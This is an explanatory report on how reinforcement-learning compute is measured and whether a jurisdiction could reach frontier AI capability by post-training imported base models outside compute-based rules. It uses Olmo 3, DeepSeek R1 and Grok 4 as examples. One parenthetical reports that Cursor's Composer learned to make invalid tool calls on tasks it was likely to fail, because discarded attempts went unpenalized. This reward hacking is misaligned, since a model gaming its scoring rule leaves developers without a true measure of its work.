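# Reinforcement-learning compute and the question of a post-training haven

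## The stages of training and the question of a haven

Developers train a large language model, a type of neural network, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network starts from random settings and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of data. The result is a base model. Post-training then trains the base model to follow instructions, reason at length or operate software. One part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

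For years pretraining used nearly all of the computing power, or compute, that went into frontier models, the most capable models of their day. That began to change in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by RL to reason before answering. Other developers followed, and RL's share of training compute has grown since. Governments had meanwhile begun to write rules that identify powerful models by their training compute, with a single huge pretraining run in mind. So a country with permissive rules might be able to produce a frontier model without hosting a pretraining run, by applying RL to a base model that someone else has pretrained. Whether it could depends partly on engineering and partly on law.

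### One model from start to finish

Most developers don't publish the details of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published them for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data, the hardware and the number of days for each stage. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

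The team first trained the network on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This stage scores the network only on prediction, not on whether its output is true or useful. Researchers track log-perplexity, the average prediction error, on unseen text; lower is better. This phase used 512 GPUs (the chips on which most AI training runs) for about nine and a half days and then 1,024 GPUs for another 35.

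Continued pretraining came next. It keeps the same score and changes only the data. The team chose 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, increased the length of text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to 65,000. The two steps together took two or three days. Ettinger and colleagues count both as part of making the base model, though other developers divide the stages differently. At this point the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has had little training as an assistant.

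In supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, the model still learns to predict tokens, but the tokens now come from good answers to example prompts. Many of these answers contain long chains of reasoning. The Olmo team then added preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

RL uses no example answers. The model writes its own attempt at a problem and, where the problem allows it, a program scores the attempt, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running tests on code. The first round of post-training, including all steps, took about nine days. After releasing the model, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension alone took some 4,700 GPU-days, about 12 percent of the roughly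 40,700 used for the initial pretraining phase. GPU-days measure how long the hardware was busy, which is not quite the same as how much arithmetic it did. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 43.8 and Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2. The two scores come from different test suites and the gap combines the effects of every post-training step, so it is only a rough guide to what post-training added.

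A toy version of the same pipeline, built around chess, makes the difference in scoring easier to see. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, including the bad moves. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles, each with a written-out search through possible continuations that ended with the correct line. In the RL stage, the models had to solve puzzles themselves, and they earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

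With scoring like that, a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward, so the algorithm would have next to nothing to reinforce. Shen and colleagues give this as the reason RL on language models always starts from a pretrained one. A haven would need somebody's base model for the same reason.

One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and the task together with its tools, simulated setting and scoring rule is an RL environment. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed a small run, the RL training of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The run had 90 training steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem, for a total of about 46,000 rollouts. If an average attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, the model wrote about 460 million tokens during this training, which used less than 0.01 percent as much compute as its pretraining.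 The method that Shen and colleagues used makes several attempts at each problem so that the algorithm can compare them and shift the model towards the better ones. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

### Operations, parameters and open weights

Training compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (such as multiplications) performed over the whole of training, not the number per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, would occupy about 53,000 such chips for a week.

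The number of operations needed to process a token depends on the model's design. Olmo 3 is dense, which means it uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token. It therefore needs the compute of a 13-billion-parameter model but enough memory for all 47 billion, so a developer who wants to train it further needs enough chips to hold the entire model. The order of the training stages does not change. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters that went through pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, fine-tuning, preference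 tuning and RL, much as Olmo 3 did.

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters and train them further. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the data, code and intermediate versions. The difference matters to a downstream modifier, a developer that further trains another developer's model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is open-weight, but Alibaba released only the finished model and not its base model, so anyone who builds on it has to start from a model that Alibaba has already post-trained.

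### Why rules settled on the pretraining run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for regulating AI through its hardware. Because compute is physical, it is easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A government can also deny chips to a buyer, and operations can be counted. Very few companies make the chips.

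Heim and Koessler gave further reasons for using training compute to trigger legal duties. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. It correlates loosely with capability and closely with cost (they estimated about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for 10²⁶), so a threshold exempts small firms. They considered it a crude proxy for risk, suitable only for deciding which models to examine more closely.

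They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, for three reasons. The known statistical laws linking compute to performance described pretraining. Developers repeatedly fine-tune the same base model, often at other companies, so measuring every version again would be a heavy burden. And fine-tuning usually took only around 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Not every legislator took the advice, and the recitals of the EU's AI Act mention fine-tuning too. But the thresholds were based on the idea of a run so large and expensive that only a handful of companies could attempt one, and rarely. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of regimes with such thresholds, found that all of them attach their duties to training compute and none to inference, the running of a finished model.

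### What a haven is

A haven here is a jurisdiction that attracts AI developers because it permits work that stricter jurisdictions restrict. The idea predates the boom in RL. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, compared the prospect to offshore finance and to ships that sail under the flags of Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety rules. He argued that if owners can avoid rules for something as large and trackable as a ship, doing so for software should be even easier. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), likewise expects that some developers who find safety audits too burdensome will move their work instead of stopping it.

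The stricter governments can respond. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a game in which states weigh the risk of such arbitrage against the drawbacks of fragmented rules. In this game, a government regulates local conduct, companies comply or try to escape, and the government then either tolerates the escape or extends its rules across borders.

One way to use a haven is to move an existing company there, but this would probably be hard. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026) argues that a departing American developer would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it, and that the president could block this with existing export controls and emergency powers. With a post-training haven, a developer in the haven obtains a base model, perhaps by downloading it, and does the rest of the work locally, so no company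 has to move.

### Three meanings of "frontier-level"

Whether such a haven could reach the frontier depends on what reaching it means, and writers use the word in at least three ways.

- **General parity.** The haven's model equals the best general models of the day across the whole range of tasks. This target moves, because the leading developers keep improving both their base models and their post-training.
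- **Parity in one field.** The model equals the best in, say, programming, and may be mediocre elsewhere. OpenAI's o1-mini shows that the two can come apart. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out, it was far smaller than o1 and could still outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics.
- **A fixed danger level.** The model can do some specified harmful thing, such as give real help with a serious cyberattack, wherever the frontier stands by then. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a line of this kind a capability threshold and keeps it apart from thresholds for compute and for risk itself. The line stays put while freely available models improve.

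A haven could fall well short of general parity and still pass a fixed danger level. A regulator worried about catastrophic misuse would care mostly about the danger level, while an investor might care only about general parity.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a post-training haven is possible runs as follows.

1. Post-training now supplies a large share of the training compute and of the capability of frontier models.
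2. A base model that can be imported is strong enough for post-training to bring it to the frontier.
3. Rules that bind pretraining do not bind such post-training.
4. A haven can obtain the base model, the chips, the training tasks and the people.

If all four hold, a permissive jurisdiction could produce frontier-level capability without hosting a pretraining run.

Premise 1 is about change over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan recall that when legislators first took up compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining took roughly 99 percent of the training budget; by mid-2025, industry observers were putting post-training at 10 to 20 percent. A stage can use little compute and still add a great deal of capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own chart of pretraining progress as showing that the company's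 capability gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

The dispute over premise 2 concerns what post-training does to a model. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, published that chart in November 2026 in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that pretraining creates the capabilities, and that fine-tuning and RL elicit what is already latent. If he is right, the base model limits how far an importer can get. He concedes that log-perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which raises capability drastically without changing log-perplexity.

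Premise 3 is a claim about legal texts, and it depends on whose compute a rule counts and whether a downstream modifier inherits any duties from the original developer. For premise 4, Sastry and colleagues give a fair list of the inputs: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. In RL, much of the data consists of environments, which somebody has to build.

The conclusion needs only the last three premises, and premise 1 is included because it makes premise 2 easier to believe. But premise 1 can also weaken the argument. If reaching the frontier takes an RL run nearly as large as a pretraining run, the haven needs nearly as many chips, and the run becomes about as easy to detect and count as the one it replaces. The argument also requires "frontier-level" to mean the same thing throughout. Evidence that a modest RL run made an open model excellent at competition mathematics supports premise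 2 for parity in that field, not for general parity.

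## Where pretraining ends and how post-training compute is counted

Premise 1 of the haven argument is about the share of a frontier model's training compute that goes into post-training. Calculating that share requires deciding where post-training starts, which operations count as training, and whose model they belong to. The share also depends on the unit. For the larger Olmo 3 model, RL comes to about half a percent of pretraining in FLOP but about 9 percent in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour).

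### Between one training stage and the next

Continued pretraining often uses data that looks like post-training data. Olmo 3's continued pretraining included thinking traces (written-out reasoning), yet Ettinger and colleagues count this stage towards the base model.

Even two accounts of the same model can divide its compute differently. Ettinger and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning as the first step of post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which measured the energy that went into the Olmo 3 models, puts this step in the "shared base" because the reasoning model and the instruction-following model both start from it. On that division, the steps after the base took about 97,000 GPU-hours for the larger reasoning model, or 8 percent of its total. If everything after the main pretraining run counted as post-training, the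 figure would be about 14 percent. Both divisions are defensible, but a comparison between two developers means little unless they use the same one.

RL-generated data used in the next pretraining run is harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains a model by RL and adds its best rollouts to a successor's pretraining data. The successor then learns by next-token prediction what the older model found by trial and error. Its compute total won't include the compute behind those rollouts unless someone deliberately adds it. A rule that counted only the successor's own pretraining would miss that compute, however large it was. Olmo 3's thinking traces are a modest example, because writing such traces generally requires a reasoning model.

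### Between training and inference

During RL, a model generates rollouts the same way it answers users, so most of the hardware in an RL run does inference. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes one RL stage that used 24 GPUs, of which sixteen ran two inference engines to generate rollouts and eight updated the weights. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split, with a small group of machines for training and a larger group for generation. The generation is part of training because the rollouts are used to update the model.

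Classifying compute by its purpose is hard when the same tokens serve users and train the model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on real use. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and deploys it. Users would have wanted those tokens anyway. If the compute that generates them counts as training, everyday use keeps adding to Composer's training total, but if it doesn't, the generation half of Cursor's RL goes uncounted.

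One compromise would be to count only the update when customers prompted the rollouts. But then two identical updates would have different totals if a customer prompted the rollouts for one and a simulated task prompted them for the other. The choice matters legally because existing compute thresholds exclude inference.

### Between an original model and a derivative

Composer raises another problem because Cursor built it on another developer's model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 started from Kimi, an open-weight model, and Cursor did further pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token.

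There are two reasonable ways to count the compute that went into Cursor's model. Counting only Cursor's own contribution shows what a company in its position has to pay for and host. Counting the whole lineage, including Kimi's original pretraining, shows what it took to create the model and is the better guide to what the model can do. A haven that imported its base model would look small on the first measure and might look like a frontier developer on the second. Cursor's extra pretraining also shows that an importer needn't limit itself to post-training in the narrow sense.

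### Counting the operations

To process one token, a model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, so each active parameter costs about two operations. This is the forward pass, and it is all that inference requires. Training adds a backward pass, which costs about four operations per parameter: two to work out how the weight should change and two to pass the error signal back to the layer before. A token used in training therefore costs about six operations per active parameter:

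pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Supervised fine-tuning follows the same formula. RL has two parts, since the model first writes the rollouts and then learns from some or all of them:

RL FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated + 6 × active parameters × tokens trained on

If the developer trains on every rollout, this comes to eight operations per parameter for each rollout token. Shen and colleagues used ten for their chess models because their method adds another forward pass, running the rollouts through a frozen reference copy of the model to help stop the trained version from drifting too far. The formulas are approximations that leave out, for example, the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

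Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, gave a lower estimate when he discussed the same formulas in an April 2026 blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in MatX. He estimated that RL takes two to six operations per parameter, depending on how many of the rollouts the developer trains on. The upper figure assumes that the forward pass that generates a rollout is reused to train on it. In systems like Instella-MoE's, one piece of software generates the rollouts and another repeats the forward pass before the update, so eight is the better figure. The two can even send the same token through different sub-networks of the model, so the Instella-MoE team recorded the choices made during generation and replayed them in training.

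The number of tokens is also harder to know in advance. A developer decides before pretraining how much text to use, but the length of rollouts depends on what the model does as it learns. For this reason, *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how best to divide an RL budget, measures the budget in rollouts. The total is the number of problems per batch, times the attempts per problem, times the number of updates. Heim and Koessler's point that developers can estimate training compute before they start is therefore only partly true of RL.

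### A worked example

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 32 billion active parameters, the same number as Composer 2.5, on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion operations, or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The developer then runs RL on one million tasks, with 64 rollouts per task and 50,000 tokens per rollout, for a total of 3.2 trillion rollout tokens. At eight operations per parameter, the RL run takes about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 14 percent of the pretraining figure. If another company did the pretraining, this developer could report 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP as its own contribution or about 6.6 × 10²⁴ for the whole lineage.

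For RL to match pretraining in FLOP, the developer would need about 22 trillion rollout tokens, three-quarters as many as in pretraining. At the same settings, this means about seven million tasks. Such a run would be enormous by the standards of open research. Morrison and colleagues report that the RL updates for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of even the 3.2 trillion in the example.

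The 14 percent figure depends on several choices, as the table shows. The rows measured in machine time assume that the update part of RL uses the chips as efficiently as pretraining does.

| How the RL run in the example is counted | Size relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| FLOP, updates only, all rollouts used | 11% |
| FLOP, generation and updates, all rollouts used | 14% |
| FLOP, the same with a reference model | 18% |
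| FLOP, all rollouts generated but only a quarter used for updates | 6% |
| Machine time, if generation is 30% as efficient as training | 23% |
| Machine time, if generation is 10% as efficient as training | 46% |

### What the totals often leave out

Developers discard many rollouts, and may drop a whole group if every attempt at the problem got the same score. Cursor at first discarded any attempt in which Composer made an invalid tool call. (Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts weren't penalized, so Cursor changed the rule.) A count based only on the tokens used in the update misses the compute used to generate the discarded attempts, which is two operations per parameter per token.

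The total can also leave out the compute used for grading, because grading often runs separately from training. In Mellum2's RL, scoring ran as separate services outside the training loop, including a sandbox for running code, a checker for mathematical answers and a language model that judged free-form text. A checker for final answers uses almost no compute. A judge as large as the model under training, reading every rollout, would add two operations per parameter per token to the usual eight, an increase of a quarter. *RollPacker* (2025) timed the RL training of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and tasks graded by a language model, and found that scoring took between 5 and 13 percent of each step.

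Synthetic data can take much more compute. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to write training examples and to filter out RL problems that the model already found too easy. All the final training runs for both sizes of Olmo 3 took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues warn against comparing these hours directly, because Frontier has a different and weaker type of chip, but the data work clearly used a significant amount of compute.

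The largest omission is usually the failed runs and experiments. Excluding data generation, Olmo 3 took 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82 percent of which went to development rather than the final runs. Development's share was 68.5 percent for pretraining and between 91 and 93 percent for RL, where the team had to test reward designs, generation strategies and settings. The team's figures imply that RL's share of GPU-hours rises from roughly 7 or 8 percent in the final runs to 17 percent when experiments are included. Olmo's developers are small by industry standards, but Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs account for only 10 to 23 percent of research and development compute spending at three major AI companies.

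It isn't always clear what published estimates cover. *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, The Decoder's report on Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of reasoning models, notes that "reasoning training" has no precise definition. Some developers include supervised fine-tuning, and others may not.

### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

By the formula, generating rollouts takes a quarter of the arithmetic in RL and the update takes three-quarters, but generation takes most of the time. In *RollPacker*, generation took about 70 percent of each step's time and the update took between 21 and 23 percent. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65 to 72 percent for generation, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports 70 to 80 percent. If the formula is right, the chips in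 *RollPacker* did nearly ten times as much useful arithmetic per second during updates as during generation.

The main cause is memory speed. In pretraining, the chips process all the tokens of a passage at once, so they can use each weight they fetch from memory on many tokens. In a rollout, the model must generate one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chips must fetch the weights again, along with stored data about the text so far. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that memory speed limits generation more than arithmetic speed does. Developers reduce the problem by generating many rollouts at once, so that the chips can use each weight they fetch on many rollouts.

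Generating rollouts side by side wastes compute because they differ in length. In *RollPacker*, chip utilisation peaked near 80 percent when a batch began, and chips that finished early sat idle until the longest rollout was done. *Fast LLM Post-training* found that GPUs in one training run spent about half their time waiting for the slowest worker. Overlapping generation and updates helps but doesn't remove the imbalance. In Olmo 3's fully asynchronous RL, the GPUs that ran the updates still spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for rollouts.

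The size of Olmo 3's RL stage relative to pretraining depends heavily on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. The 18.7 billion tokens in the RL updates imply about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about half a percent of the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP used for the 5.5 trillion tokens of initial pretraining. The token figure leaves out discarded rollouts, but even if the team had generated five times as many tokens as it trained on, the share would stay below 1 percent. Yet preference tuning and RL, with RL by far the larger part, took about 9 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining and 7 percent as much energy. GPU-hours are more relevant for anyone trying to detect a run from its chips or power supply, and they make RL look much larger than a FLOP threshold would.

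Engineering changes can reduce GPU-hours while increasing the number of operations actually performed. With speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. In the 2026 experiments, this made the generation stage 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and whole RL steps about 1.4 times as fast, with no visible change in accuracy. The number of operations rises because the chips do extra arithmetic on guesses that the main model rejects.

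Training cost is proportional to GPU-hours as long as every hour has the same price. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the larger Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million, based on 1,024 GPUs at $2 an hour for 56 days, including crashes and restarts. This proportionality breaks down when a developer uses different chips for different jobs. Because generation depends so heavily on memory, a developer could run it on cheaper hardware that would be a poor choice for pretraining. RL also has costs that no measure of compute includes, because people have to choose the tasks and design the rewards.

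### Why the cost of rollouts favours longer pretraining

So far we have treated the base model as fixed, but a developer that expects to generate trillions of tokens in RL, and more for its users, has a reason to pretrain a different one.

The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Under this rule, a fixed pretraining budget gives the lowest prediction error when the model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers often "over-train", using a smaller model and more data than the rule prescribes.

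In the worked example, the developer could have spent the same 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP training a model with 64 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That is closer to the Chinchilla ratio and would probably give a somewhat better base model. But every rollout token would take twice as much compute, so the RL run would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 8.2 × 10²³. Serving each user would also take twice as much compute.

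In his lecture for Patel, Pope tried to work out how far this should go. He started from the rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often smallest near the point where they are equal. The rule is exact if one cost is proportional to some quantity and the other to its inverse. For other power laws, the best balance depends on the exponents, which Pope didn't fit. He applied the rule to pretraining, RL and serving, and proposed that each should get about a third of the total. Patel suggested that training as a whole might instead equal serving, and Pope accepted that he couldn't tell from his method which split was right.

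The compute for pretraining, RL and serving is proportional to the number of active parameters, so that number cancels and only the tokens remain. Pope concluded that a model should have roughly equal numbers of tokens in pretraining, RL generation and serving. He initially applied the correction for inefficient generation in the wrong direction, and Patel pointed out that RL should have fewer tokens than pretraining because each one takes more machine time. If generation is about 30 percent as efficient as training, as Pope guessed, RL in the worked example would take as much machine time as pretraining at about 14 trillion rollout tokens, not 22 trillion.

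To estimate over-training, Pope supposed that a frontier model serves 50 million tokens a second for two months, or about 200 trillion tokens. Patel had heard that one such model was pretrained on a similar number, 150 trillion. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, the Chinchilla rule would recommend only 2 trillion training tokens, so it would be over-trained about a hundredfold. The traffic and model size are guesses, the pretraining figure is hearsay, and Pope called the exercise guesswork. The conclusion that such models are over-trained is more secure than the factor of a hundred.

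Some experimental evidence supports the direction. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets one budget for pretraining and another for inference, and lets the model make several attempts at each question. With a fixed inference budget, a model a tenth of the size gets ten times as many attempts. The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 small models and found it best to train a much smaller model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They then trained such models, which did better than Chinchilla-style ones across a range of inference budgets. However, all the fitted models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The advantage survived supervised fine-tuning, although the over-trained models were harder to fine-tune, and the study didn't include RL.

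A haven would benefit from importing an over-trained open-weight model. The original developer has already done the extra pretraining, and rollouts take little compute for a model of its quality.

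## How large reinforcement-learning runs have become

Post-training DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 5 percent as much machine time as pretraining its base model. xAI later claimed to have run RL "at pretraining scale", but did not say how much compute it used in total. By late 2026, Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, was using perhaps a fifth to a half as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

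These figures aren't equally reliable. Some are disclosed by the developer, some are estimated by outside analysts with partial information, and the rest are inferred by arithmetic from disclosed numbers and an assumption about, say, the price of a chip.

### The first reasoning models

The Allen Institute's OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, gives a low baseline. *mSFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, calculates the FLOP for each stage of OLMo 2's training. All of post-training, including the generation of rollouts, took 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the total, and the largest of the three models had the smallest share. Heim and Koessler's figure of around 1 percent for fine-tuning was, if anything, high for a developer like this.

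OpenAI had gone further by then, though it's hard to say how far. When it announced o3, the successor to o1, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. On that chart, o3 has ten times the compute of o1. OpenAI released o3 only four months after the full version of o1, which it had previewed in September 2024. The presenters didn't explain the compute axis, but Epoch AI argued that it almost certainly shows RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25 percent, which would be very unlikely if that were all the compute used to train it. The argument is convincing, but it gives only the ratio of o3's RL compute to o1's, because Epoch AI had no figure for o1.

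Epoch AI used R1, an open-weight model with similar test scores, as a stand-in for o1. Epoch analyst Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL generated about 2 trillion tokens and took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of about $1 million. That would be 20 percent of the compute used to pretrain the base model, DeepSeek-V3. The estimate fits the formula in the previous section, since multiplying 37 billion active parameters by 2 trillion tokens and by eight operations per parameter per token gives almost exactly 6 × 10²³.

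The number of tokens was a guess, but DeepSeek later published figures that allow a check. They appeared in September 2025 with the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

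According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that applied RL directly to the base model, without fine-tuning. Training R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts V3's pretraining at about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip, so the total for R1 was 5.5 percent of pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate was between three and four times too high, both in dollars and as a share of pretraining.

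Even the 5.5 percent figure depends on what is counted and in which unit. It falls to about 1.7 percent without R1-Zero, and is probably lower in FLOP than in GPU-hours, as it was for Olmo 3. Including DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which its accounting omits, would raise it.

The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used almost the same number of chip-hours, 140,000 on H100s. Epoch AI converted this to roughly 10²³ FLOP by assuming that the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed. Nvidia had built its model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, so the RL used less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. The two RL runs were about equally large, and their sizes relative to pretraining differ mainly because Meta used more than ten times as much compute for pretraining as DeepSeek did. Nvidia had also fine-tuned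 its model on reasoning written by R1, so the model benefited from RL compute that is counted only in DeepSeek's total.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI that all companies were still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

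### Grok 4 and the claim of parity

Six months later, xAI wrote in *Grok 4* (2025), its launch announcement of 9 July, that it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale". It attributed this to infrastructure and algorithms that made its training six times as compute-efficient, and to a large collection of new problems with checkable answers in fields beyond mathematics and code. The run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". A chart in the announcement plots Grok 4's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, against an axis labelled "Compute", but the text gives no total in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars.

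"Pretraining scale" could mean that RL used the same number of chips as pretraining, the same machine time or the same number of operations. For example, if RL took as much machine time as pretraining, but generating rollouts was 10 to 30 percent as efficient as training on them, the formulas in the previous section imply that RL performed a third to two-thirds as many operations as pretraining.

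It is also unclear what grew more than tenfold. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that Grok 4 used more than ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* instead applies the figure to the two models' whole training, and notes that xAI had not published a model card or an account of how it built Grok 4. Musk's remarks at the launch fit this broader reading. According to R&D World, he said that each of the last two versions had taken about ten times as much training as the one before, a hundredfold increase since Grok 2.

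The two readings can't both be right unless xAI pretrained Grok 4 with far more compute than Grok 3. If pretraining stayed the same, adding an RL run of equal size would only double the total. For the total to grow tenfold with RL and pretraining equal, pretraining would have had to grow about fivefold. Palazzolo's version better fits the announcement, whose sentence about compute describes the RL run.

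Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, went further at the launch and said that Colossus had allowed ten times more RL compute than had gone into any rival model. His rivals had disclosed too little for him to have calculated that from published figures.

The claimed parity is at least physically possible. Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions estimates that put xAI's largest training run near 10²⁶ FLOP. If each GPU in Colossus was about as fast as an H100 and ran at 30 percent of its peak speed, the cluster could do that much computation in 19 days. At 10 percent, which may be more realistic for RL, it would need about two months. xAI therefore had the hardware for an RL run of this size, but the only evidence that it carried one out is its own statement at a product launch.

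### What DeepSeek and Xiaomi have published since

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) puts the model's post-training budget at more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost in its introduction, but describes the same 10 percent as the RL training budget in its results section. These budgets differ by at least the cost of supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek first used RL to train a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and programming, then used them to generate fine-tuning data for the final model. Including the specialists' RL would make the RL total larger.

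Pretraining is less of a problem, because DeepSeek continued pretraining for V3.2 on only about 950 billion tokens, 6 percent of the 14.8 trillion it had used for V3. If 10 percent refers to V3's pretraining, the V3.2 budget was at least 270,000 H800-hours, nearly twice the total for R1. On that reading, DeepSeek's RL compute roughly doubled in eleven months, and it may have grown more, since the company gave only a lower bound.

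DeepSeek also listed too little post-training compute as one of three reasons open models were falling behind proprietary ones, which implies that it believed proprietary developers were using more. It expected more RL to further improve its own model's reasoning.

An RL run can grow even if its share of compute stays the same. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek pretrained the larger V4 model, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. If DeepSeek had kept RL at 10 percent, the RL run would have roughly tripled too.

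DeepSeek has been expanding its training tasks as well as its compute. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it kept a standard recipe of fine-tuning, RL and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own attempts and learns from a stronger model's predictions on them. It attributed essentially all the gains from post-training to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks and environments. RL requires suitable tasks for the model to attempt, so the supply of tasks limits how much compute a developer can usefully use for it.

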